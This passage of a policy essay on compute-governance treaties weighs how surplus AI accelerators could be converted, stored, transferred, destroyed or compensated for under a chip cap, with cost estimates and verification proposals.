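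The other safeguards conflict with scientific uses. Many large simulations need fast links, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no study of a bandwidth limit that would stop leading-edge training without hindering these simulations. Some simulations also repeat the same steps at regular intervals, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that such work can set off their detector.

Simulation does better than inference on the carrier test, because few people expect simulation to become more important than AI. The clause would have to define simulation narrowly, since "scientific computing" could easily include training an AI model to design proteins. Even then, simulation could probably use only a small part of a large surplus.

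### Inference after AI agents

Current rules on computing power mostly concern training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the thresholds in laws such as the EU AI Act depend on how much computing went into training a model. A conversion clause that likewise limited only training would let owners move any number of chips to inference.

That looks riskier than it did a few years ago, because AI agents now do research and seem to do it better with more inference. *TasteVal* (2026) measured how efficiently Claude Opus 5.0 used computing power for experiments in AI research tasks. Its efficiency rose with the amount of inference it used to think about the experiments. The most intensive setting was 1.38 times as efficient as the next one down, at 53% more total cost. The confidence interval for that step ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true gain could be zero, but the overall trend was upward.

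Barnett notes that training a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. If one copy needs 16 chips, 100,000 chips converted to inference could run 6,250 copies at once. Barnett concludes that once a model can automate AI research, governments would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running it.

The best counterargument is that agents still have to test their ideas, and inspectors can monitor the computing power that experiments use. If experiments are the bottleneck, extra inference will add little. Scher reports that researchers disagree about how severe this bottleneck is. The *TasteVal* results are a reason not to rely on the bottleneck, because agents that thought longer got more out of the same experiments.

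US export controls have already had a flaw like that of the 1922 treaty's carrier rules, which limited guns but not aircraft. The controls restricted processing speed, but inference also depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. IFP, an American think tank, criticised the US government for mostly exempting Nvidia's H20 although the chip was powerful at inference. Three Chinese firms had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, for over $16 billion.

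Inference therefore fails the carrier test, at least for models that can do AI research. Banning inference altogether would be very disruptive, since people use existing AI systems for many other things. A better rule would put converted chips under a separate ceiling, as the naval treaty did with carriers, and measure their memory bandwidth as well as their speed. Inspectors could also scan what users ask the models to do, though Scher warns that users might disguise forbidden research as something else.

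Permission to run inference should expire every few months unless inspectors renew it. If it didn't expire, governments would have to agree to end a use that had become dangerous and profitable. Inspectors with doubts about a facility might be able to slow its chips instead of shutting it down. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for controls that slow a chip by degrees, because a complete shutdown also disrupts harmless work.

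### How fast stored chips lose value

Storage is simple and quick, but expensive for the owner. An analyst quoted by SpaceDaily warned that AI chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three to four years. At a steady rate, that is 38% to 54% a year, or between half and two-thirds over eighteen months. Fortune (2026) reported that an H100 made $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a working chip becomes almost worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns.

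SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a recent recovery in rents for older chips that most observers had not expected. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised prices. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest chips and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older ones. The shortage may already be easing, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply.

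In mid-October 2026, H100s were renting for $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A chip rented out all year at that price would bring in $24,000 before running costs, almost as much as the $25,000 that Rahman assumes it costs to buy. An owner who stored the chip for a year would lose that revenue.

A stored chip loses value much faster than it becomes less dangerous. Its price falls because newer chips do the same work more cheaply, but a government preparing to break an agreement may be willing to pay more to run older ones. Storage therefore suits short periods, such as a wait for ratification or for a buyer, and should have a time limit, such as two years. The owner would then have to transfer the chip, use it to replace a retired one, or destroy it.

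### Transfer to a buyer below its limit

Transferring the excess accelerators to another owner wastes none of them, but it leaves the world's total unchanged and works only if another owner is below its limit. Buyers would offer less because they would know that the seller had to sell.

The chips might also go to the wrong user. CNAS (2026), another American think tank, warns that a company in China can easily redirect chips to another company. Its example is Huawei, which probably used a company called Sophgo as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. CNAS suggests location checks as a partial remedy. A chip would exchange signals with a server in a known place, and the delay would show how far away the chip could be at most. If the reply arrived within one millisecond, the chip would be no more than 150 kilometres away, because signals cannot travel faster than light. But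 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says existing chips are probably too insecure for this, since someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make another chip impersonate it.

Until location checks are reliable, inspectors should count the chips on arrival. Chips should count toward the seller's total until inspectors have seen them at the buyer's site, so that the seller has a reason to make sure they get there.

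### Destruction in two steps

Governments could copy the two-step scrapping rule of 1922 if the first step removed something slow to replace. Owners could remove the network switches that join the chips in each rack, and inspectors could store the switches in another country. Switching off the power would also be quick, but owners could restore it in minutes. A million chips in racks of 72 would fill about 13,900 racks. If 100 teams each dealt with four racks a day, they would finish in five weeks. Spare switches would need the same controls so that owners could not fit replacements.

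Future chips might be faster to disable. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each accelerator, so that disabling it would not depend on a single part. Even 10,000 of these circuits would need fewer than 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the number in an H100. But this would not help with chips that already exist.

In the final step, inspectors would watch the owner shred the processors and memory, and would match the remains to serial numbers. The draft on If Anyone Builds It counts surplus and broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. It also forbids owners from destroying chips unsupervised, because they could hide chips and report them as scrap.

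Destroying chips does little good if factories can replace them. At 30 million H100-equivalents a year, the industry would make another million in 12 days. Production therefore has to be limited before chips are destroyed, or at least at the same time. Once that limit exists, destruction is the best choice for old chips, which are worth little to their owners but could still train a forbidden model. Owners of newer chips should look for a buyer first and store the chips while they wait.

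### Who bears the loss

Neither draft discussed above provides for compensation in its articles on chips, so private contracts would determine who paid. A buyer might lose its deposit. A chip designer might have to pay for parts it could no longer use, as Nvidia did when it took the H20 charge. The foundry would lose future orders, and a lender might be left with collateral that nobody could legally switch on.

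Suppose a buyer orders 1,000 accelerators at $25,000 each and borrows $5 million for the deposit. Apart from the $25,000 price, these figures are invented. By the cutoff date, the designer has finished 400 chips at a cost of $10,000 each and spent $1.8 million on parts for 300 more. It pays the foundry $600,000 in fees to cancel the last 300, which brings its spending to $6.4 million. Nobody has room under the cap for the finished chips, so the designer has to destroy them. Inspectors let it sell the separate parts for $500,000, and it returns the buyer's deposit.

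| Compensation rule | State pays ($ million) | Designer's gain or loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −5.9 |
| Money spent, less what the parts fetched | 5.9 | 0 |
| Market value before the announcement | 10.0 | +4.1 |
| Market value after the cap | 0 | −5.9 |

If the contract let the designer keep the deposit and the state paid nothing, the designer would lose only $900,000 and the buyer would lose $5 million. If the buyer then went bankrupt, the lender would bear most of the loss. Unless the treaty or national law sets a rule, one sentence in a private contract can therefore determine who bears the loss.

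Paying companies nothing for their surplus chips costs the state least and discourages stockpiling before a cap, but it also gives companies a strong reason to hide chips and lobby against the agreement. A state that wants to pay fair market value must choose between the price before the cap and the price after it, when a surplus chip is worth nothing because nobody may switch it on.

Compensation based on money spent is easier to audit, but it overpays for old chips, so the state should deduct for age. On the more pessimistic estimate above, an H100 bought for $25,000 would be worth only $2,500 after three years, so its owner would gain $22,500 by handing it in for the full price.

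The fairest rule is probably for the state to pay owners and designers what they can prove they spent, minus resale income and a deduction for age. It should pay nothing for lost profits or for orders placed after the cutoff date. Companies that kept ordering while governments openly discussed a cap took some of the risk, but taxpayers have good reason to share the cost because the limit is meant to benefit everyone. The state should pay only once inspectors certify that a chip is destroyed, and it should first pay lenders with a claim on the chip. At $5.9 million for each 1,000 chips ordered, cancelling similar orders for a million chips would cost $5.9 billion, about 5% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter.
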